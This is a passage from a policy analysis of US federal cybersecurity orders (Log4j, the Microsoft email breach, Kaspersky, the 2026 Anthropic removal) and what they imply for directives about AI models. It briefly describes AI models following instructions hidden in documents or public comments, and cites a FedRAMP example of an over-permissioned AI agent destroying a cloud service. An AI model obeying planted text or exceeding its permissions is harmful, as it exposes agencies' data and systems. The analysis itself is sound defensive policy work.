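While the board was finishing its report, a CISA team was investigating a breach at a civilian agency. The attackers had entered in February 2022, about two months after the directive's deadline, through a server running VMware Horizon, which lets staff use their office desktops remotely. VMware had released updates for the Log4j flaw in December 2021, but the agency had not installed them on this server.

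CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester*, a joint advisory with the FBI, describes the attack. The intruders used the flaw to run a command that stopped the server's antivirus program from scanning the main drive. They then installed software that mined cryptocurrency on the server. Next they moved to a second machine, collected passwords and created an administrator account for the whole network. They reached the domain controller, the machine that manages accounts and access, and set up hidden connections on several other machines so they could return.

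CISA noticed the intrusion in April, when it searched older records from EINSTEIN, the intrusion detection system it runs across civilian agencies. The records contained traffic between the agency and an address that attackers were known to use when exploiting this flaw. CISA informed the agency, whose own investigation found signs of compromise. The team worked on site from mid-June to mid-July, and CISA (2022) published the advisory on November 16. CISA and the FBI attributed the attack to hackers sponsored by the Iranian government but did not name the agency.

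The order should have prevented this. CISA classed the server as a public-facing application and an update existed, so the agency should have installed it immediately. The advisory does not explain why the agency didn't. It may have overlooked the server, or known about it and failed to act. The case is therefore firm evidence that the order did not get every machine fixed, but weaker evidence that poor records were to blame.

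It also shows the value of a check that does not depend on an agency's own report. If the agency did not know about the server, it could not have reported it to CISA by December 28. EINSTEIN's traffic records revealed the intrusion anyway, though only about two months after it began. For a hosted AI model, records of traffic to the vendor's servers might similarly reveal users whom an agency had missed, if those users connected to the vendor directly. If they reached the model through another company's product, the traffic would go to that company.

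### Lists of components

After Log4j, officials promoted the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a piece of software. An agency with such a list for every product could search for "Log4j" and find each product that contained it, even inside other components. A May 2021 executive order had already directed agencies to consider using these lists in government purchasing. Goldstein said in January 2022 that they were among the main ways to avoid a repeat.

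In 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organizations that already used lists of software components, and none reported that the lists had helped them find vulnerable copies of Log4j. Producers described components in different ways and sometimes left out the version number, which an agency needs to tell a safe copy from a vulnerable one. These inconsistencies also made the lists hard for software to read. The board thought the problems could be solved and recommended that developers supply the lists with their products.

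A complete list of each product's components would show an agency which products contain a given component, but the agency would also need to know where it runs those products. The board found that there was no central software inventory across federal agencies. It recommended that CISA explore creating one and map the components that government software depends on.

An order about an AI model would need the same two kinds of information. An agency that has bought access to a model directly can probably find the contract and the accounts. But the model may be a component of a program the agency bought from another company, such as one that sorts letters or answers staff questions by sending the text to the model. The agency may never have dealt with the model's maker, and its AI use case inventory would help only if it recorded which model the program used.

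A conventional software bill of materials might also miss a hosted model, because it lists the code inside a product and the model runs elsewhere. The vendor could add the model and its version to the list, but could also switch to another model overnight without sending the agency any new software. The vendor would have to update the list with each switch to keep it accurate.

AI models can also be attacked indirectly, as Log4j was. Log4j treated text from outsiders as instructions, and AI models can similarly follow instructions hidden in a document or message. A public comment form might look unrelated to AI even though an internal program later sends the comments to a model to summarize. As with Log4j, the agency would have to trace the text through the whole stack to find out who could reach the model.

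CISA could reuse its shared database in such an emergency to list products that contain or connect to the affected model. Vendors could fill in much of it quickly, because they know which models they use. But a directive binds only agencies, so it could not compel vendors to answer, and an agency's right to the information would depend on its contract. If a vendor did not reply before the deadline, the agency would have to decide whether to disconnect the product without knowing if it used the compromised model.

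## The 2024 order after the breach of Microsoft's corporate email

CISA issued Emergency Directive 24-02 on April 2, 2024, after Russian state hackers had stolen email from Microsoft, including messages between the company and federal agencies. Agencies could not disconnect or patch Microsoft's corporate email, which the company ran for its own staff, as they could the copies of SolarWinds Orion and Log4j on their own machines. They would depend on the vendor in much the same way if someone compromised a hosted AI model.

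### How the attackers obtained federal email

The attackers began in late November 2023 with a password spray, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Microsoft (2024) disclosed that they got into an old account in a test environment and used its permissions to open a "very small percentage" of the company's mailboxes, including those of senior executives and of cybersecurity and legal staff. At first the attackers were looking for what Microsoft knew about them. The group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, had earlier broken into SolarWinds.

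Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024, and announced it a week later on its blog and in an investor filing, which Board Cybersecurity's *MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces. The company said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems, and promised to notify customers if they needed to act. On January 25, Microsoft published advice for security teams in *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024).

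By March, Microsoft (2024) reported, the attackers were using information from the stolen email to break into other systems, and had reached some of the company's source code and internal systems. Some of the emails contained login details that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the company was contacting those customers as it found the details. The attackers had also increased some activity, such as password sprays, as much as tenfold between January and February. Microsoft still had no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosted for customers.

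Microsoft's January statement may have been accurate at the time. But an agency that relied on it would have had no particular reason to change its passwords. The agency also could not have checked the statement, because only Microsoft could search the mailboxes that the attackers had opened.

### What agencies had to do

The order applied only to "affected agencies", meaning those whose correspondence Microsoft had identified as stolen. Microsoft and CISA had already notified them. CISA's *ED 24-02* does not give their number or names, but sets out this timetable for 2024:

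| Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Agencies deal with any password, access token or other login credential known or suspected to be compromised |
| April 8 | Agencies report to CISA on the status of all required actions |
| April 30 | Agencies reset credentials in the connected applications, deactivate applications they no longer need, and check account logs for misuse |
| April 30 | Agencies identify the full content of their stolen correspondence and analyze its effect on their security |
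| May 1 | Agencies report again, then weekly until they have dealt with any compromised credentials |
| September 1 | CISA reports on all agencies to the Secretary of Homeland Security and OMB, with a copy to the National Cyber Director |

The work on credentials began with agencies that had learned of a compromised login, either through details from Microsoft or in another way. Every affected agency had to review its stolen correspondence, including those with no known compromised logins. If the review revealed further compromised logins, the agency had to notify CISA, reset them and check how they had been used. CISA would then agree on new deadlines with the agency, so some of this work could continue after April 30.

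Agencies had to check the logs of sign-ins and issued access tokens because changing a password keeps an attacker out in future but does not show whether the attacker has already used the old one.

The danger came from what the attackers had learned from the stolen email, so CISA's order focused on making that information useless. CISA did not order agencies to disconnect Microsoft's products. Disconnection would have interrupted much ordinary government work without recovering the email, and there was no evidence that the attackers controlled the services agencies used.

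### Microsoft's part was voluntary

The order applied to Microsoft's agency customers but not to Microsoft itself. Because the company did not run its corporate email on an agency's behalf, CISA had no statutory power to require Microsoft to secure those accounts or hand over the stolen messages.

According to CISA's order, Microsoft "has represented" that it would give agencies the metadata of any stolen emails that contained login details. Metadata typically includes a message's sender, recipients and date, but not its text. Microsoft also "agreed" to supply metadata for all the stolen federal correspondence if asked by the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, a multi-agency body that had volunteered to be the government's single point of contact for the incident. The order sets deadlines for the agencies but none for Microsoft's deliveries.

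The agencies then had to find the text of the messages, and CISA promised instructions for this. An agency could presumably find many of them in its own mailboxes, but would have had trouble if it had deleted its copies. It also could not easily tell whether Microsoft had missed any stolen messages. A cautious agency could have treated every email it had exchanged with Microsoft as stolen. It would then have relied less on Microsoft's list, but would have had to search more messages and possibly change many passwords unnecessarily.

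Agencies also relied on Microsoft to remove the attackers from its network. In March, Microsoft still described the attack as ongoing. Agencies could protect their own accounts, but if the attackers had stayed in Microsoft's systems, they could have kept collecting information there.

Microsoft cooperated, so the case doesn't show what CISA would have done if the company had refused. Microsoft also helped organizations outside CISA's authority. When CISA (2024) published the order, it advised other organizations to contact their Microsoft account teams and gave federal, state and local officials a dedicated Microsoft address for assistance.

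HSToday reported that CISA closed the Microsoft order in January 2026, along with nine others, partly because changes in practice had made it obsolete.

### Eleven weeks from disclosure to directive

CISA issued the order 81 days after Microsoft detected the breach and 74 days after Microsoft announced it, but had issued the SolarWinds order within hours of the first news reports. The delay was probably due more to missing information than to slow drafting. In January, Microsoft had not publicly reported any stolen customer credentials, and CISA needed to know whose email the attackers had before it could say which agencies should act. The order does not give the date when Microsoft first identified federal correspondence, so it is unclear how much of the delay was CISA's.

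The affected agencies also went without help for less than the whole interval, because Microsoft and CISA had notified them before CISA issued the order. Some may have reset their passwords by then.

CISA sent the order to agencies privately on April 2. The news site CyberScoop reported it two days later, according to an article carried by the vulnerability database Vulners, and CISA published it on April 11, three days after agencies' first status reports were due. Secrecy may have given agencies time to change their credentials before the attackers learned what the government knew, but it offered little protection after CyberScoop's report.

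### Other ways to put pressure on a vendor

An agency can use its contract to require a vendor to give prompt notice of a breach, preserve logs or help with an investigation, none of which CISA can demand from the vendor. But the agency has to negotiate these terms before an incident, and they may differ between agencies.

FedRAMP offers a more uniform approach, but it signs no contracts with cloud providers and states that it has "no legal enforcement authority". It can ask a provider to correct a problem and, if the provider refuses, suspend or revoke its authorization, which FedRAMP now calls a "certification" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026).

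Revoking a certification would not by itself disconnect the service. Each agency that uses the service has granted it an authorization to operate, in which an official formally accepts the risk, and would have to withdraw that authorization separately. The threat of revocation is also more credible against a small vendor that needs government customers than against Microsoft, whose sudden removal would harm the agencies too.

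FedRAMP also requires providers to report incidents, but it is unclear whether this duty applied to the Microsoft breach. The procedures that FedRAMP replaced in 2026 covered actual or potential harm to the security of the cloud service. The attackers had instead broken into Microsoft's corporate email, although the stolen credentials could have given them access to customers' accounts. Compliance was generally poor. FedRAMP acknowledged in an April 2026 proposal, *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, that most certified providers rarely reported incidents to it.

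The new rules cover incidents that affect or are likely to affect the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data. The provider must notify FedRAMP and its agency customers, and its first report should list the agencies likely to be affected. Agencies lacked that information after Microsoft's first announcement. The table combines the deadlines in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* with the default times that FedRAMP (2026) sets for responding to its emergency messages.

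| Certification class | First report of a serious incident | Response to an emergency message |
|---|---|---|
| D (formerly High) | 15 minutes | 12 hours |
| C (formerly Moderate) | 1 hour | 3 p.m. Eastern on the second business day |
| B (formerly Low) | 6 hours | 3 p.m. Eastern on the third business day |
| A (pilot) | 6 hours, recommended | 3 p.m. Eastern on the fifth business day |

The reporting deadlines are less strict than they look because the clock starts only when the provider has concluded that it must report the incident. FedRAMP accepts in its *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) that this may be hours or even days after detection. Providers must evaluate incidents "promptly", but FedRAMP sets no fixed deadline for this. A 15-minute deadline would therefore have made little difference in January 2024 if Microsoft did not yet know that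 the stolen email included federal credentials.

Under the new rules, FedRAMP also no longer expects providers to report agency incidents directly to CISA. Agencies must do this themselves, because a provider can't judge how much a breach matters to an agency's work. This should make the reports more useful, but CISA may learn of a breach later if the agency is slow to report it. Some older contracts may still require the provider to report to CISA.

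Most existing certificate holders do not have to follow the new reporting rules until January 1, 2027, and many have a grace period until June. The rules would apply to a hosted AI model if its vendor held a certification. FedRAMP added ChatGPT to its list of priority AI services in September 2025. FedRAMP's examples of the most serious incidents include an AI agent with excessive permissions destroying a cloud service.

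Public pressure can influence a vendor even without legal force. When Microsoft first announced the breach, it promised to apply its current security standards to its older systems immediately, even if this disrupted its business. It had a strong reason to reassure customers and investors, who were learning of the breach that day. But it had already announced a wider security program in late 2023, so publicity was probably not the only reason for the promise.

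### Reaching vendors in an emergency

FedRAMP can help with a directive only if its messages reach the vendors. In September 2025, FedRAMP emailed cloud providers about CISA's order on Cisco firewalls and found that a significant number had outdated security contacts or accepted messages only through a customer portal that required registration.

The problem was still unresolved on October 15, when CISA issued a directive on equipment from F5, a networking company. State-backed hackers had stolen some of F5's source code and information about flaws in its products. FedRAMP "requested" that providers check their systems and deal with affected devices within a week, but unaffected providers did not have to reply. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if it had not responded. This saved paperwork but was risky,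 because an agency could not distinguish a provider with no F5 equipment from one that had never seen the message. Just over two weeks earlier, FedRAMP had found that it could not reach many providers.

New FedRAMP rules took effect on January 5, 2026. Providers had to keep a working email address for FedRAMP, pass emergency messages to a senior security official, and complete the required actions on time. FedRAMP phased in the penalties, starting in March with public notice of failures, followed by removal from its marketplace in May and a three-month ban on relisting in July. A FedRAMP official told MeriTalk that a provider must be reachable to keep its authorization.

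When CISA issued its order on Cisco networking equipment in February, FedRAMP now worded its instructions to providers as requirements, but the penalties did not yet apply. By April 23, when FedRAMP (2026) passed on an updated version of the 2025 firewall order, it could threaten to name providers that did not respond. Providers had until the end of the next day to patch devices that showed no signs of compromise. They also had to unplug the devices' power supplies by April 29, because an ordinary restart would not remove the malware.

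FedRAMP first tested the contact system on March 9, 2026, when it messaged all 635 cloud services in its marketplace. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that 80% responded and that 93% of those met the deadline, so about a quarter of all services either responded late or did not respond. The response rate was 88% for High services, 77% for Moderate and 80% for Low. In a real emergency, agencies would have had to follow up on the more than 120 services that did not respond, though FedRAMP considered the results a sign that the system worked.

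The July test went much better. FedRAMP (2026) received responses for 652 services, or 99%. It received none for the other ten, which included products from Accenture Federal Services, CGI Federal and Forcepoint, despite sending reminders and asking the agencies using these services to help contact the vendors. It then named the ten services publicly and gave their vendors until August 4 to submit a corrective plan or lose certification the next day. As of December 1, FedRAMP had not announced whether it had revoked any certifications.

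The threat of revocation probably contributed to the improvement, since the July test was the first after the grace period ended. But the test was easier than a real emergency. FedRAMP's rules require at least ten business days' public notice of a test, and providers had a week to complete a form confirming that they knew about coming rules and would adopt some of them (FedRAMP, *Emergency Test*, 2026). The result shows that FedRAMP can now reach nearly all certified vendors within a week, but not how quickly they could investigate or repair a compromised service. FedRAMP announced another test on November 10, but had not published the result by December 1.

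## The 2017 order to remove Kaspersky software

On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find and remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company. The department issued the standing order, Binding Operational Directive 17-01, itself because CISA did not yet exist. It feared that the Russian government might use the software to enter agency computers, and it acted without evidence that this had happened. The later orders on SolarWinds, Log4j and Microsoft each responded to a break-in or a known flaw. An order against an AI vendor could be based on suspicion, as the Kaspersky order was.

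### The case against the company

Eugene Kaspersky founded the company in 1997, and by 2017 its technology had more than 400 million users. In September 2017, US federal agencies held licenses worth less than $54,000, only about 0.03% of the US subsidiary's annual US sales, according to the district court's opinion on the lawsuits that followed, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al* (Kollar-Kotelly, 2018).

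To find malicious files, antivirus software needs to read almost everything on a computer and run with the highest privileges. The department's analysts warned that someone who controlled such a program could copy a file on the pretext of inspecting it, install malicious code disguised as an update, or set the program to ignore an intruder's tools. Kaspersky's products also automatically sent customers' data to servers in Russia or accessible from there.

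The department concluded that Russia could exploit the software's access with or without Kaspersky's consent. It pointed to ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and to Russian laws that let the security service, the FSB, intercept traffic on Russian networks and compel companies to help it. Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, wrote that these risks existed whether or not anyone had already misused the products.

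Jeanette Manfra, the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, made the same argument to Congress two months later. She said that choosing an antivirus product is ultimately a matter of trust, and that the department did not trust this one enough (Manfra, 2017, *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive*). She also told the hearing that the department had no conclusive evidence of a breach through Kaspersky's software, according to Technology Decisions' *No proof Kaspersky tools used to breach US fed systems*.

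An AI agent could raise the same concern, since it may be able to read an agency's files, run commands and send data to its vendor. As with Kaspersky, CISA would have to assess the vendor's owners, staff and legal obligations, because testing the software could not show what a government might later force the vendor to do.

### Ninety days before removal

The directive gave agencies 30 days to report which Kaspersky products they had, 60 days to submit a removal plan, and 90 days before they had to start removing anything. During those 90 days, Kaspersky could try to persuade department officials to reconsider.

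| Date in 2017 | Agencies | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Receive the directive | Receives a letter with the department's concerns and an invitation to respond |
| October 13 | Must have reported the products they found | |
| November 10 | | Submits its response, after a one-week extension |
| November 12 | Must have submitted removal plans | |
| November 29 | | Meets department officials |
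| December 6 | | Learns that the department has upheld the directive unchanged |
| December 12 | Must begin removal, then report every 30 days until they finish | |

Antivirus software protects the machines it runs on, so agencies had to plan before removing it. The directive, which CISA publishes as *BOD 17-01*, required each plan to list the number of machines affected, what those machines did, which security functions would be lost, and any replacement product. Agencies also had to estimate costs and list their contracts with Kaspersky.

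The directive did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. This made the search easier, but it left a gap in an order meant to keep Russia from secretly gaining access to agency computers. An order to remove an AI vendor's products would, with the same exception, miss the vendor's models built into other companies' software. Such models are hard to find, as Log4j was.

The Federal Register's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) also allowed any other business that the order harmed to respond, but none did. The department did not consult Kaspersky before issuing the order. Eugene Kaspersky had written to the department in July offering information, and the department replied in August that it would be in touch, but the company did not hear from it again until the day of the directive. The company therefore had notice before the removal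 deadline, but not before the government publicly called its products a security risk.

### How many agencies had the software

By November 14, 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and about 15% had found Kaspersky software, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017). Most of the affected agencies had received it in a larger package of security services rather than buying it directly, according to Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017). An agency that checked only its contracts with Kaspersky would therefore have missed many copies. In December, DHS put the number of affected agencies at 14.

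Some agencies began removing the software before day 90. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) examined 12 agencies, two of which had found the software. One removed it before the 60-day deadline, and the other finished on December 6, the day the department made its final decision. The department said agencies that acted early did so on their own initiative, as part of their ordinary duty to manage risk.

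By April 2018, about seven months after the order, every civilian agency had told the department that it had removed the products or never had them. The department closed the directive in July. It had promised to check progress independently as well as through agencies' reports, but GAO found that it relied on the reports alone. The department's scans could not detect software inside agencies' networks, and it lacked the staff for manual checks. Seven months is therefore how long agencies took to report removal, and nobody outside the agencies confirmed that they had found every copy.

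### Congress's ban and the lawsuits

Congress passed its own ban while the department was still considering Kaspersky's response. President Trump signed it into law on December 12, 2017, as section 1634 of the annual defense policy act. From October 1, 2018, no part of the federal government could use any product or service that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". Unlike the directive, the ban covered national security systems, and its wording appears to include Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

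Six days after the signing, Kaspersky sued the department over the directive. It mainly claimed that the department had violated its Fifth Amendment right to due process by harming its reputation and business without first letting it contest the evidence. Kaspersky Lab's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) called the 90-day process "illusory" because the damage began on the first day. The company's US retail bookings in the last quarter of 2017 were 61% lower than a year earlier. Kaspersky also argued that the department had never described the risk as urgent, so it could not justify acting before hearing the company's response.

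Kaspersky's second claim was that the department lacked adequate evidence for its decision, which the Administrative Procedure Act requires. The company said the department had relied mainly on uncorroborated news reports, some with anonymous sources. Duke had also reviewed classified information but said the unclassified material was enough.

The government argued that the directive was a prediction about risk and so did not require proof of wrongdoing. In the Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018), the government argued that Kaspersky had received the complete unclassified reasoning and a chance to rebut it, and that the company had no right to notice before the department proposed to act.

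The courts never decided whether the directive was lawful, because Kaspersky could not show that cancelling it would remedy the company's injury. Congress's ban would still have kept Kaspersky software out of federal systems. The ban did not take effect until October 2018, but Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found it implausible that an agency would buy and install the software only to remove it a few months later. The ban would also have continued to harm the company's reputation.

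Kaspersky had tried to remove this obstacle with a second lawsuit, filed against the ban in February 2018. It argued that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws. Kollar-Kotelly dismissed both suits on May 30, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissals on November 30.

The government conceded that the ban singled out Kaspersky, so the second case depended on whether the ban was a punishment. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Tatel (2018) wrote for the appeals court that it was not. The most important test was whether the burden on Kaspersky was so out of proportion to the law's stated purpose that Congress must have meant to punish the company. The law's purpose was to protect federal computers, and everyone else remained free to buy Kaspersky's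 products.

Kaspersky proposed milder alternatives, such as an expiry date or a requirement that the company stop operating in Russia. The court found that each would either protect agencies less well or burden the company almost as much. Kaspersky also argued that Congress should have left the matter to debarment, the ordinary procedure for barring a contractor from future government work. But debarment would have left installed copies in place and allowed existing contracts to continue. Duke had rejected debarment for the same reasons in September 2017.

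The court also compared the ban with historical punishments such as banishment and laws barring suspected communists from jobs. It concluded that the ban was closer to a customer taking its business elsewhere. Public statements by Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had proposed the ban, showed that she wanted to protect federal systems and showed no intent to punish.

Tatel accepted that Congress could not know whether the software would ever have caused harm, but held that Congress did not have to wait to find out. The judges did not find that Kaspersky was in fact dangerous. They used the records of congressional hearings only to establish what Congress had been told, without deciding whether it was true.

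These rulings give Congress considerable freedom to ban a supplier by name, but they settle much less about directives. They leave open whether the department gave Kaspersky enough notice, whether news reports were sufficient evidence, and how to weigh a company's reputation against a suspected risk. If CISA issued a similar directive against an AI vendor and Congress passed no matching ban, the vendor could argue that cancelling the directive would restore its sales, and a court might then have to answer those questions.

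### Where Congress gave the order

Congress acted first in the case of TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. As with Kaspersky, officials feared what a foreign government could make the company do, in this case hand over users' data. The No TikTok on Government Devices Act, enacted on December 29, 2022, gave OMB 60 days to write rules, in consultation with CISA and other agencies, for removing the app from executive agencies' devices. OMB issued its instructions on February 27, 2023, and gave agencies 30 days to remove the app and block new installations, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Removal was therefore due about three months after enactment, which is about how long agencies had before they had to start removing Kaspersky's software. The statute gave ByteDance no procedure for contesting the decision before removal.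 It also gave the removal a firmer legal basis than a directive would have, but Congress had to pass the law first, so this route is poorly suited to emergencies.

Neither the directive nor the TikTok law stopped private customers from using the products. In 2024, the Commerce Department went further and barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity products in the United States.

### Why the department did not use its emergency power

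By September 2017, the department had been able to issue emergency directives for almost two years but had never done so. GAO counted only one by November 2019, on tampering with the system that directs internet users to websites. The department does not appear to have publicly explained why it chose a standing order for Kaspersky instead.

An emergency directive would have required a substantial threat. The department might have met that test, since a reasonable suspicion was enough and Russia had already attacked US targets. But a sudden claim of emergency would have been open to challenge, because officials had voiced concerns about Kaspersky since early 2017 and the department had no conclusive evidence that anyone had used the software against an agency.

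The department also wanted to end present and future use of the products. Emergency directives are meant to be short-lived, so a standing order suited a permanent removal better. In 2018, Congress created a separate procedure for excluding suppliers on security grounds.

The statute did not require the department to notify Kaspersky before issuing a standing order. The department may have offered the company a chance to respond partly to prepare for a lawsuit. The process produced a written record that the department could defend in court, and it gave agencies time to find replacements.

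The department could have used an emergency directive to tell agencies to disable the software within days, then considered the company's objections afterwards. This would have closed the suspected route into federal systems sooner. It might also have weakened Kaspersky's argument that nothing justified acting before a hearing, if the department could support its claim of urgency. However, some machines would have had weaker protection against ordinary malware for a time. Only 14 agencies had the software, and both affected agencies in GAO's sample removed it before they had to, so a shorter deadline was probably feasible for at least some of them.

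The department could also have used the two kinds of order in sequence, with an emergency directive to suspend the software while it heard from Kaspersky and then a standing order to make the removal permanent. If CISA suspected an AI vendor, this approach would let agencies disconnect its models quickly and leave the decision on a permanent ban for later. CISA would still need grounds to call the threat substantial, and a vendor's foreign ties alone might not be enough.

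## The 2026 removal of Anthropic's models from federal agencies

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models. He gave the order in a social media post, without a CISA directive. Some agencies cut off access within hours. Federal workers could log back in less than six weeks later, after a court ruling. The episode is the best available evidence of how fast agencies can drop or replace an AI model, although Claude had not malfunctioned or been hacked.

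The Defense Department wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no vendor could hold a veto over the department and that its other vendors had never raised such concerns. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted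 these events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Five measures with different legal grounds

Within a week, the government had taken five measures against the company.

| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it affected | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | None cited | Every federal agency | A San Francisco court barred agencies from carrying it out |
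| Hegseth's post, February 27 | None cited | All companies doing business with the military | The same court ruled it unlawful |
| Steps by the General Services Administration (GSA), February 27 | Trump's post | Agencies that bought or tested Claude through GSA | GSA reversed its removals after the court's first ruling |
| Pentagon designation, March 3 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Suppliers to the department's national security systems | The San Francisco court ruled it unlawful |
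| Pentagon designation, March 3 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Suppliers of information technology to the department | The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it |

GSA buys goods and services for other agencies. On the day of the post, it removed Anthropic from USAi, a platform where agencies test AI models, and from its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of products at pre-negotiated prices. It also ended an agreement that had made Claude available across all three branches of government, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. Agencies had paid $1 a year under that agreement. These steps cut off anyone using Claude through USAi and made Claude harder to buy, but an agency with its own contract still had to take its own action.

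Hegseth's post was the broadest measure. He forbade any company that did business with the military to have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. Lin found that no statute allowed Hegseth to do this.

### The law that followed the Kaspersky affair

Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in December 2018, a year after banning Kaspersky by name. The act created a general procedure for supply chain exclusions, which keep a supplier's products out of federal systems or contracts on security grounds.

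The act offers two routes. In the first, a council of officials from OMB, GSA, Homeland Security, the Pentagon and other departments recommends excluding a supplier or removing its products. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue the order for civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can issue it for their own areas. The supplier receives notice of the recommendation and has 30 days to respond.

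The second route, section 4713 of title 41, lets the head of one agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own technology purchases. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend the exclusion. The agency head must then find in writing that it is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The supplier again normally has 30 days to respond, but the agency head can act first if national security urgently requires it. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the supplier has 60 days to challenge the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington.

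The Pentagon used section 4713 for its own purchases. Nobody appears to have used the council's procedure, although it was the obvious way to remove a supplier from civilian agencies lawfully. Anthropic would have had a month to respond. An emergency directive could have applied during that month only if CISA had shown a substantial threat. That would have been difficult, because the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden.

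The Pentagon's other designation relied on section 3252 of title 10, which grew out of a 2010 law and covers only national security systems. Section 3252 defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", whereas section 4713 refers to "any person". It also requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but Lin found no sign in the record that the Pentagon had done so. CISA must also use the least intrusive means, so a directive against an AI vendor would be easier to defend if CISA recorded the alternatives it rejected.

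### How quickly agencies acted

The following timetable combines Lin's findings with press reports, mainly The Hill's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026), FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*.

| Agency | Timing | Action |
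|---|---|---|
| GSA | February 27 | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi |
| Office of Personnel Management | February 27, shortly after the post | Blocked access to Claude |
| Health and Human Services | Notice to its AI leaders within an hour of the post | Disabled staff access, but kept systems built on Claude under review |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | February 28 | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model |
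| State | By March 2 | Switched its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | By March 2 | Announced an end to all use |
| Treasury | Announcement on March 2 | Made Anthropic's models unavailable by the end of the week |
| Veterans Affairs | March 3 | Suspended Claude for Government until further guidance |
| Homeland Security | Early March | Told its technical staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall |
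| Energy | Early March | Its nuclear security agency ordered work with Claude to stop, but the department was still reviewing its uses on March 17 |
| Defense | March 5 | Gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |

Agencies could evidently stop staff from using a hosted chatbot almost at once. In most of the early actions, they switched off accounts or blocked a connection, which takes much less work than finding every program that sends text to Claude. The dates therefore measure how quickly agencies cut off direct access, not how long complete removal took.

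Part of the variation came from the order itself. Trump told agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but also announced a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that used it "at various levels". The Associated Press's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) applied the six months to the Pentagon, while FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* applied them to every agency that used the products. Agencies also read the post differently. NASA told FedScoop it would meet the six-month deadline, while the personnel office stopped using the technology that Friday.

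Nearly three weeks after the post, several agencies still had no formal guidance beyond it, according to The Hill. An AI adviser at one civilian agency said leaders had told staff to stop using Anthropic's products and promised details later. Officials did not know whether the order covered contractors who used Claude in their own work but not directly in government work. A technology official said some political appointees seemed to be giving orders based on social media.

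The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff in December 2025, and thousands of them had a few hours to save their work before losing access. The department's first email promised to preserve users' histories, according to FedScoop. But a department leader told The Hill that people had lost chats and coding projects, and that phasing Claude out gradually would have been merely annoying. The department may have kept copies that staff could not access.

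The following Monday, the department told its divisions' information officers to find out which systems depended on Claude and identify alternatives, but not to change anything yet. It had therefore cut off its staff before it knew what else relied on the model. Cutting off access first could be right in a real compromise, because every hour of access might do harm. There was no such danger here, and the department could have given people a few days to save their files.

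Trump's post also did not include the reporting requirements that CISA puts in its directives. Agencies did not have to list their uses of Claude or confirm that they had ended them, and there appears to be no public government count of how many did. The closest substitute is a March court statement by Anthropic's head of public sector, who said that six agencies had ended their contracts or stopped using its tools, and that ten more had contracts or used its tools through third parties, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*.

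### Switching to another model

The State Department replaced the model behind StateChat, its internal chatbot, by the Monday after Trump's Friday post. Thousands of employees use StateChat to summarize, draft and translate. The department had built it to work with more than one model, and a source with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that the order showed this approach was right.

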